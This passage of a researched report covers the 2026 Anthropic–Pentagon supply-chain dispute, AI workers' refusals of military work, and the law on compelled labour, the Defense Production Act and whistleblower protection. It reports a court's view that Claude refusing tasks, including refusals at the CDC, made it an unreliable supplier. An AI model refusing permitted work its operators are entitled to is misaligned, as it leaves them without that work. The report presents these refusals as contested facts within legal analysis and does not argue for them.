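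In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse tasks, however noble its intentions. He concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

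The judges read the evidence of unreliability differently. The D.C. Circuit majority held against Anthropic both the refusals at the CDC and the argument over the overseas operation. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. On her account, there is little evidence that Claude would fail soldiers. But the appeals court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and judges rarely overrule the military on that question.

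In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) confirms that the majority did not require bad intent. Almost any supplier that builds limits into its software could fit the majority's definition.

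### The position in December 2026

The military has largely stopped using Claude, although it relied on the model during the war with Iran, after the talks had failed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the military was about to move its last classified work to other models. The department had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all activities involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

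On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

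Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's products. The company's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved public-sector security teams could now use a Mythos model on Amazon's cloud for American government work. Approved customers can use it on data covered by arms-export rules. This access is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic would sabotage its own software, though it is consistent with the narrower complaint that Claude might refuse a military order.

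Anthropic has survived its refusal. It had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, but Lin's preliminary order in March limited the damage. In November Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Unlike a smaller firm dependent on defence contracts, it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

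### What staff did, and what their employers signed

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was accurate, since Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use" of its model on classified systems. So staff at competing companies had some influence over whether Anthropic's refusal would hinder the military.

Hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same two uses, and warned that the government was playing the companies off against each other. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for similar limits. In March, 38 employees of AI companies, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California court. They argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from openly debating the technology's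 dangers. OpenAI and Google staff also filed a brief in Washington, speaking for themselves, not their employers.

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording applied the weapons limit only where law or department policy already required human control, so a policy change could weaken it. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". After an outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

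Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. Her departure, the clearest individual withdrawal in the dispute, did not reverse the deal.

In July OpenAI published principles saying its defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. On paper these are close to the limits for which Hegseth had punished Anthropic. The department may have cared more about who would interpret the limits than about their wording. Staff and public pressure may also have won OpenAI better wording. Pressure probably helped with the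 surveillance clause, which came within days of the outcry.

In late April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The next day The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google could not veto lawful operations. Google's staff had achieved more in 2018, when a letter and a dozen resignations were enough to end a military contract. By 2026 Google had reason to fear that the government would treat it as it had treated Anthropic, and competitors were ready to take the work.

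Anthropic's own staff had less to protest about, since their employer had refused. But it had refused only two uses, so an employee who objected to all weapons work would still have disagreed with the company. Amodei's internal memo, which was highly critical of both the department and OpenAI, leaked to the press within days, and he apologised for its tone. Government lawyers later cited the memo as evidence that Anthropic was hostile, although the press report appeared the day after the formal designation.

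### Travel controls in China

China has put more direct pressure on individuals, though the evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that the Americans might arrest an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The advice was not an exit ban, but those who travelled reportedly had to tell the authorities their plans beforehand.

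Two weeks later The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had surprised American competitors that January, had been made to hand in their passports. If the report is correct, this amounts to an exit ban, even if a company holds the passports. Neither DeepSeek nor the government has published such a rule, and the number of people affected is unclear.

The best-attested case is that of Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had called Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them not to leave the country while officials reviewed the sale. The account of the travel ban comes from anonymous sources, but the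 review was public, and in April the Chinese government ordered the sale undone.

None of these reports describes anyone being forced to do military work. The officials seem to have wanted to keep knowledge and ownership in China. But the army could still ask for help later, as Soviet officials did with Kapitsa 11 years after they first stopped him from leaving the country.

### Pressure on individual staff

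An American AI engineer who resigns over a military contract will usually find another job quickly, but the government and employers still have some power over individual engineers.

A foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, so resigning may mean leaving the country. The Trump administration revoked foreign students' visas over political speech in 2025, which shows that it will use immigration status against people whose views it dislikes. There is no documented case of it using immigration status to force an AI researcher to do military work.

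Security clearances also give the government leverage over staff, because no one can work on classified projects without one. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former government cybersecurity chief who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and to suspend those of people at the company where Krebs worked. One person's actions could therefore put colleagues' clearances at risk. No AI employee is known to have lost a clearance for objecting to weapons or surveillance.

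Equity gives employers more power over staff than it gives the state. Staff often receive much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, and the large sums they can lose by leaving early can keep them on a project without any threat. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that under the company's exit terms they could lose their vested shares if they did not promise never to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the terms, which were meant to prevent disclosure. Nobody has shown that a government used shares to get military work done.

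Prosecution is the most serious risk, but it applies to taking or revealing secrets, not to resigning. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, a case unrelated to refusing military work. Trump's threat of "criminal consequences" in February was more relevant to such refusals, because it concerned Anthropic's help during the phase-out and could in principle have reached the company's executives. No charges against them are known.

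## What the law says about compelled work and refusal on grounds of conscience

Most of the coercion in the Iraqi and Soviet cases would break international law today. The law protects an engineer much less if he or she objects to lawful weapons work and risks dismissal rather than prison.

### Forced labour

In 1930 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 29, which defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" that the person has not volunteered to do. Barzan al-Tikriti's request to Hussain al-Shahristani closely fits this definition, because he told the imprisoned al-Shahristani that anyone unwilling to serve did not deserve to live. The definition also covers Jafar Dhia Jafar, who agreed to serve while Barzan was holding him.

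Several of the convention's exceptions could cover weapons work. The convention allows compulsory military service, as long as the work is purely military. During the Second World War the US Army assigned drafted scientists and technicians to Los Alamos through its Special Engineer Detachment, and a state could probably still do something similar. The convention also exempts work in emergencies such as war, fire, flood or famine. The ILO's supervisors read this exception as covering only a sudden danger, and only while it lasts, so it would not justify a weapons programme that runs for years.

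Another exception covers work by people convicted in court, provided that a public authority supervises it. The Soviet prison design bureaus would often not have qualified. A secret police board, not a court, sentenced the artillery designer Mikhail Tsirulnikov, and Andrei Tupolev had been designing a bomber for more than a year before any court sentenced him.

A government could avoid the exception's limits by having a court convict the people it wants. Convention 105, which the ILO adopted in 1957, makes this harder by banning forced labour as a punishment for holding political views and as a way of mobilising workers for economic development, even after a conviction. A state can still convict a scientist of spying, as Iran did with Omid Kokabee, and deny that the conviction was political.

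The original text of Convention 29 also let governments use forced labour under certain conditions during a transitional period. The ILO's *Forced Labour Convention, 1930 (No. 29)* (1930) notes that those provisions no longer apply.

Enforcement is weak. Iraq had ratified both conventions by 1962, nearly two decades before Barzan visited his prisoners. The Soviet Union ratified Convention 29 in 1956, three years after it closed the department that ran the prison bureaus. China ratified both in 2022, while the United States has ratified only Convention 105. The ILO can investigate and criticise a government, and in 2000 it asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labour there. But it has no court that a detained scientist could appeal to. Convention 29 requires states to make forced labour a crime, but when the secret police use it, the government would have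 to prosecute its own officers.

### Prisoners of war and people under occupation

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are more specific about what work a state may demand in wartime.

| Who | Rule | Limit on forced work |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | Third Convention, Articles 49 and 50 | Captors may not make officers work at all, or put other ranks to work in the metal, machinery or chemical industries |
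| Enemy civilians living in a country at war | Fourth Convention, Article 40 | The host state may not demand work directly related to military operations |
| Civilians under occupation | Fourth Convention, Article 51 | The occupier may demand work for its army's needs, public utilities or the population's basic needs, but none that would involve people in military operations |

The rule for prisoners of war comes closest to banning forced weapons work outright, because almost every weapon is made by one of the three excluded industries. The rule on occupation leaves more room for argument. A power station is a public utility, so Russia could claim the right to make some Zaporizhzhia staff keep the plant safe. But Article 52 forbids an occupier from restricting job opportunities to push people into working for it.

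Article 54 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, a rare conscience clause, bars an occupier from punishing public officials or judges who stop doing their jobs for reasons of conscience, though the occupier may remove them from their posts. The clause does not exempt them from the work that Article 51 allows the occupier to demand.

These rules would not have helped most of the scientists in the best-known cases. They apply to people in the hands of a foreign power, but Shahristani, Tupolev and Kokabee were prisoners of their own governments. The rules also did not yet exist when the Soviet Union took Germans east in 1945. A 1929 convention had banned using prisoners of war for work directly connected with the fighting, but the Soviet Union had not joined it.

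### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's 2017 Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers is the international text that most directly supports refusal on grounds of conscience. It recognises researchers' right to withdraw from a project "if their conscience so dictates" where the project undermines human welfare, dignity or human rights, or is "dual use" (suitable for both civilian and military purposes). It also recognises a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. The 1974 version accepted withdrawal only "in the last resort". UNESCO dropped those words in 2017, so a researcher no longer has to try everything else first.

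The UNESCO recommendation covers researchers in private companies as well as universities. Because it is only a recommendation, a researcher who withdrew from a project could cite it to an employer or perhaps a court, but could not sue under it. The only regular check is that UNESCO's members report on how they apply it. It also doesn't address who pays the researcher afterwards. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

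### The Defense Production Act

A government can also put legal pressure on a firm and leave the firm to deal with its staff. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. Officials use the first power regularly, including for software. The government has made little use of the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as aluminium and copper (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

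Officials call a priority order a "rated order". It must carry a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is for national defence or emergency preparedness, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. The company must fill it before unrated work, even if that means breaking other contracts, and its subcontractors must also comply with rated orders. The act protects the company from paying damages for contracts it breaks for this reason.

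Anyone who wilfully disobeys a valid order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, so the main threat is that prosecutors could charge its executives. Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order.

#### Could it force a company to change a model?

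The government may want an existing model without the contract terms that limit its use. It could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the law's reference to conditions is very broad. The company could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

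An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, notes that some agencies believe they can order products a company doesn't normally make. He thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government's best counterargument is that the act defines services to include developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining.

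In the nearest precedent, a federal magistrate in New York refused in 2016 to make Apple help investigators get into a locked iPhone, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The government had relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law. Its position would be stronger under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which expressly allows compulsion. A company could also argue that retraining a model would force it to express values it rejects, in violation of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

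#### Why it does not reach the engineer

Even if the government won in court, it would still need the people who know how the model works, because only they could retrain it. *Priority in contracts and orders*, a section of the U.S. Code, excludes "contracts of employment" from the power to prioritise contracts. The president can therefore order a company to deliver a product, but he cannot use the act to stop its engineers from resigning. The act originally included a power to settle labour disputes, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

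The US Constitution would probably stop Congress from closing this gap in peacetime. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Alabama law that let the state jail workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. A self-employed consultant sells services without an employment contract, so the consultant's position under the DPA is less certain, but he or she could make the same constitutional argument.

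The company can still dismiss an engineer who stays and refuses, but if many of its specialists left together, it might be unable to fill the order. The criminal penalty is for wilful disobedience, so a company that had really tried to comply would have a good defence. Prosecutors would have to show that it could have done the work and chose not to, the same problem Saddam Hussein's son-in-law faced with his centrifuge engineers.

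#### How long the power lasts

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed briefly in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress moved the expiry date that December from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending bill then moved it to 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Donald Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

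A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act for five years and narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A contract dispute with one supplier would no longer be enough. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so the new condition might not stop a president determined to use the power. The bill had no counterpart in the Senate by August.

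Trump has mostly used other parts of the Defense Production Act, which offer companies money. In October 2026, for example, he invoked it to let the government fund oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

### Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. American officials often cite it as proof that any Chinese company or engineer must help the security services on request.

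Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, read the law more narrowly. In 2018 the Beijing firm Zhong Lun told the US communications regulator that the law gives intelligence agencies no power to make manufacturers plant backdoors in their equipment. Supporters of this reading cite the words "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's rights. Article 28 punishes obstructing intelligence work, and it is not obvious that merely declining to help counts as obstruction.

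Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that this argument about wording misses the point. A company that thought an agency had exceeded its powers could not challenge it in an independent court, and officials have many other ways to hurt a company that disappoints them.

The narrow reading fits the text better, at least for weapons work. Designing a missile is not intelligence work in any ordinary sense, although handing over a model's weights or a customer's data might be. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 applies more directly to weapons work. Once the state has declared a mobilisation, it can direct military research and production and call on most adults of working age for defence service. But Clarke's objection applies to this law too. A Chinese engineer deciding whether to refuse would care less about what Article 7 means than about what officials would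 do next, and there is hardly any public record of people who tried to refuse.

### Three court cases on refusing lawful work

Courts in the United States and Germany have decided a few cases about employees who objected to work that was entirely legal.

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel for industry. When the company closed his department, it transferred him to one that made tank turrets. Every other department open to him also made weapons. The company would not lay him off, so he quit and applied for unemployment benefits. Indiana refused them because it considered his reason for leaving personal and unrelated to the job.

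In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Indiana had violated Thomas's freedom of religion by making him choose between his faith and a public benefit. Indiana had pointed out that Thomas was willing to make steel that might end up in a weapon, and that another Jehovah's Witness at the plant had no objection to making turrets. The court replied that judges should not decide whether a believer has drawn a reasonable line.

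Thomas's case was against the state, and it won him unemployment benefits but not his job. The court protected only beliefs rooted in religion. American employment law goes somewhat further. Employers must try to accommodate a worker's religious objections unless this would substantially burden the business, and the federal agency that enforces the rule also counts moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. Someone with a lifelong objection to killing might qualify, but an engineer who thinks one particular contract is reckless probably would not.

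Grace Pierce relied on professional ethics. She was the only doctor on a team at Ortho, a New Jersey drug company, that was developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea, partly for infants and children. The formula contained 44 times as much saccharin as regulators allowed in a diet drink, and some researchers suspected that saccharin caused cancer. In 1975 the company decided to go ahead with the formula. Pierce refused to help start trials on patients, citing the Hippocratic oath. Her manager took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

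An American employer can normally dismiss staff for any reason or none. In *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court created a right to sue if the dismissal violates "a clear mandate of public policy", and held that a professional code of ethics can sometimes supply that mandate. But it ruled against Pierce because it found the Hippocratic oath too vague to settle a dispute about saccharin. The company also still needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission before it could test the drug on anyone, so the court saw the case as a disagreement between doctors. The judges warned of chaos if one researcher could decide whether a project should continue "according to his or her individual conscience".

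An engineer would find it even harder than Pierce did to rely on a professional code. The main codes for engineers and computer scientists tell members to protect the public, but none clearly forbids weapons work, and many AI researchers belong to no professional body.

The German case is the most favourable to people who refuse. Researchers at a German subsidiary of Beecham, a British drug company, were working on a drug to stop vomiting in cancer patients. According to a company document, the market for it would grow considerably in a nuclear war, because radiation sickness also causes vomiting. The researchers feared that armies would use the drug to keep irradiated soldiers fighting, which could make a nuclear war look more winnable. They refused to continue, and the company dismissed them.

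Lower courts sided with the company. In May 1989 the Federal Labour Court overturned that outcome and sent the case back. It held that an employer must take an employee's conscience into account when assigning work, because the constitution protects freedom of conscience. The objection did not have to be religious, and judges were to ask only whether the employee sincerely felt bound by it, not whether it was correct. The lower court then had to consider whether the researchers could have foreseen the conflict when they took the job, whether the company urgently needed them for this work, whether it had other work for them, and how often the problem was likely to recur.

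This gives a German employee a right to be considered for other work, but the company may still be able to dismiss them if it has none to offer. Most objectors at an arms manufacturer would also lose on the question of whether they could have foreseen the conflict. On that question, an engineer who joined an AI company when its rules prohibited weapons would have a stronger case than one who joined after it had signed a military contract.

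### Illegal orders and lawful ones

Pierce would have had a much stronger case if the trials had been illegal. Many American courts protect employees who refuse to commit a crime, even in states that otherwise let employers dismiss people freely. In 1985, for example, the Texas Supreme Court allowed a deckhand named Michael Hauck to sue his former employer, who he said had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water. A placard on board stated that this was illegal, and he had telephoned the Coast Guard to check. But the court protected him only if his refusal was the sole reason for his dismissal.

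Whether a weapons engineer can refuse work because it is illegal depends on the weapon and the country. The United States makes it a crime to develop biological or chemical weapons, so an American scientist ordered to do the biological weapons work that Ken Alibek did in the Soviet Union could refuse on those grounds. German law now makes it a crime to help develop nuclear weapons, except NATO's, so a German physicist has a legal argument that the eighteen signers of the Göttingen declaration did not have. An American warhead designer at Livermore has no such argument, because the United States builds its nuclear warheads lawfully.

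Most military AI is also lawful. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy permits them after a review. An engineer who thinks a model is too unreliable to choose targets may be right and still have no illegal order to refuse. An employer that has signed the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause can answer most objections by saying that the contract allows only what is legal. Engineers have stronger legal grounds for refusing to work on surveillance of Americans, because some of it is plainly illegal. But they have to decide before any court has ruled, often without seeing the government's legal reasoning. In Texas, at least, a sincere but mistaken belief that the work is a crime may not protect an engineer who refuses it.

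## Reporting channels and protection from retaliation for AI staff

Suppose a manager at a California AI company tells an engineer with a security clearance to remove a safeguard from a model for a classified customer. The engineer believes the customer will use the model to search Americans' messages without legally required warrants. California protects employees who refuse to break the law, but if she refuses, the company can give the task to someone else. To stop the work, she would have to tell someone with the power to stop it. Whether the law then protects her depends on her job, what she reports and, above all, whom she tells.

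| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit, early injunction |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701, in force | Staff of defence contractors | Illegality, gross waste, abuse of authority, public danger | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement, the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, jury trial |
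| 50 U.S.C. 3234, in force | Staff of intelligence contractors | Much the same | Inspectors general, agency heads, congressional intelligence committees | Review inside the government |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, in force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, sometimes the public | Set by national law, with interim relief |
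| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Employees and contractors, past and present | Illegality, public danger | Managers, public bodies, including Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | AI staff and contractors, past and present | AI dangers, security flaws, illegality | Congress, the Justice Department, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay |

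### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger. The act defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition covers safety teams but leaves out most engineers and all outside contractors. The engineer in the example could perhaps argue that anyone in charge of a safeguard is managing risk. If that failed, she could use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a manager.

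The danger also has to be a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An autonomous weapon might meet this definition, but surveillance does not, however many people it affects.

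Even then, the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Unlawful federal activity is still covered, so the engineer could still have a claim, but she would have to judge the legality of a secret programme, probably without seeing the government's legal opinion. She needs only "reasonable cause" for her belief, which should protect an honest mistake, but she wouldn't know whether a judge agreed that she had reasonable cause until after she had spoken.

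The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The federal body could put a secrecy clause in the contract and then argue that the clause overrides the right to report. That argument might fail, because a promise to keep secrets from outsiders need not conflict with reporting to another federal authority. But the federal body writes the contract, and the engineer may never see it.

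SB 53 gives strong protection to the people it does cover. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether the punishment would deter colleagues from speaking up.

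Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the whistleblower monthly and pass the reports to officers and directors quarterly. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counted this channel among the law's useful features. But anonymity offers little protection on a classified project that only ten people know about, and directors without clearances could not receive the details.

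Reporting to the state attorney general carries a different risk. The attorney general's office may forward staff reports to the federal government after considering the risk to national security, among other things. Forwarding a report makes sense if a company has hidden a dangerous model, but it also means a federal agency may read a complaint about itself.

Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of staff reports each year. Until the first one appears, outsiders can't tell how often staff use the law.

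### Defence contractors

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon is a defence contractor, and its staff have had some form of federal protection since 1986. *Contractor employees*, a section of the U.S. Code, protects anyone who works for a contractor or subcontractor from retaliation for reporting a violation of law related to a Defense Department contract, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It covers reports to any member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the department's contract managers, law enforcement, a court, or whoever investigates misconduct at the employee's own company, but not reports to journalists.

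An employee whose company retaliates has three years to complain to the department's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency head refuses or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. Employers can't make staff sign these rights away.

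Congress wrote this law mainly to deal with contractors who cheat the government, and it works less well when the government wants the misconduct. The official who decides whether to reinstate the engineer runs the organisation whose project she complained about. The inspector general is supposed to be independent, but in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A jury trial is the best safeguard, but it comes late, and the law lets the company tell the jury that the agency refused to help her.

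The law also has a gap when officials order the retaliation. A company may not punish a whistleblower even at an official's request, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If the customer gives a mandatory order to take the engineer off the contract, and the official has the power to give it, the company may have a complete defence, and she has nobody else to sue under this law.

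Enforcement has been poor in the nuclear industry, the one closest to weapons work. *Whistleblower protections expanded to include government contractors* (Wise, 2016) describes an audit of how the Department of Energy handled complaints at ten of its largest nuclear facilities. The audit followed reports of retaliation at Hanford, where the United States had made plutonium for bombs. The auditors examined 87 complaint files and found that the department had issued only two violation notices in 20 years for retaliation by contractors. The department depends on its contractors more than any other civilian agency does, which may be why it was reluctant to punish them.

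Both houses of Congress have voted to close the gap for retaliation ordered by officials. The Senate passed its bill without objection on 21 May 2026 (full text in Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would deny officials the authority to request a reprisal, and the inspector general's findings could lead to discipline for an official who requested one. It would also protect "refusing to obey an order" that would require breaking a law or rule related to a contract. The House passed a similar bill on 20 July. In the debate, Representative Burlison of Missouri, who managed the bill on the floor, cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that a lack of protection discouraged contractors from coming forward (Congressional Record).

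The refusal clause would help the engineer, since present law protects only disclosure. But under the bill, someone who discloses needs only a reasonable belief that the law is being broken, while the refusal clause covers orders that "would require" a violation. An engineer who refuses and turns out to be wrong about the law might get no protection.

Both bills would protect contractors as well as their employees, which could in theory help a company that the government punishes for speaking to Congress. But most of the remedies are still orders requiring a contractor to stop a reprisal, and it is unclear what a company could win if the department itself were responsible for the reprisal.

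Neither bill had become law by late November. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains that the House and Senate still had to reconcile the bills, which differ mainly in that the House version excludes intelligence contractors. The House bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 21 July, according to the U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not finish work on them before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

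### The order on contractors and Congress

On 20 November 2026 Trump made it riskier for contractors to talk to Congress. The White House's Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), requires every federal contractor and subcontractor to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever officials decide is privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts or their right to bid for new ones. Higham (2026) noted in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers and were planning several investigations.

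The order doesn't mention employees, and it can't cancel rights that Congress has granted them. But the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) warns that no court has decided whether an instruction under the order could count as a nondiscretionary directive. If so, the order would widen the gap that Congress was trying to close. The article also warns companies against requiring all contact with Congress to go through their lawyers, because this could unlawfully restrict individual staff.

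Companies themselves have less protection. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* reported that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the order "clearly unconstitutional". But she pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a contractor from losing its contracts for answering Congress.

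This could expose the engineer even if nobody breaks the law. If she tells a committee what she knows, the committee will probably ask her company for documents. The company then has to inform the White House, which learns what the committee is asking about and can work out who might have told it, especially on a small classified project with few possible sources.

### Intelligence contractors

If the customer is an intelligence agency, the defence-contractor law probably doesn't apply. The law excludes disclosures about intelligence activities and anything an employee learned while working for an intelligence agency. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department but also of the intelligence community, so an engineer who worked for it would fall under the exclusion. The Senate's bill would remove this exclusion.

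Since 2018, a separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, has protected staff of intelligence contractors who report illegality, abuse of authority or serious danger to certain inspectors general, the head of the agency, the director of national intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees. But an employee who suffers retaliation can't sue under it. The inspectors general review the complaint, and the agency head decides what to do about their findings. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have also been very reluctant to question the reasons for revoking a security clearance.

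The best-known test of these channels came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, and the acting director of national intelligence then had seven days by law to send it to Congress. He withheld it for several weeks on the advice of the White House and the Justice Department, and Congress received it only after its existence had become public. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020. Although this complaint eventually reached Congress, a less prominent one might not have.

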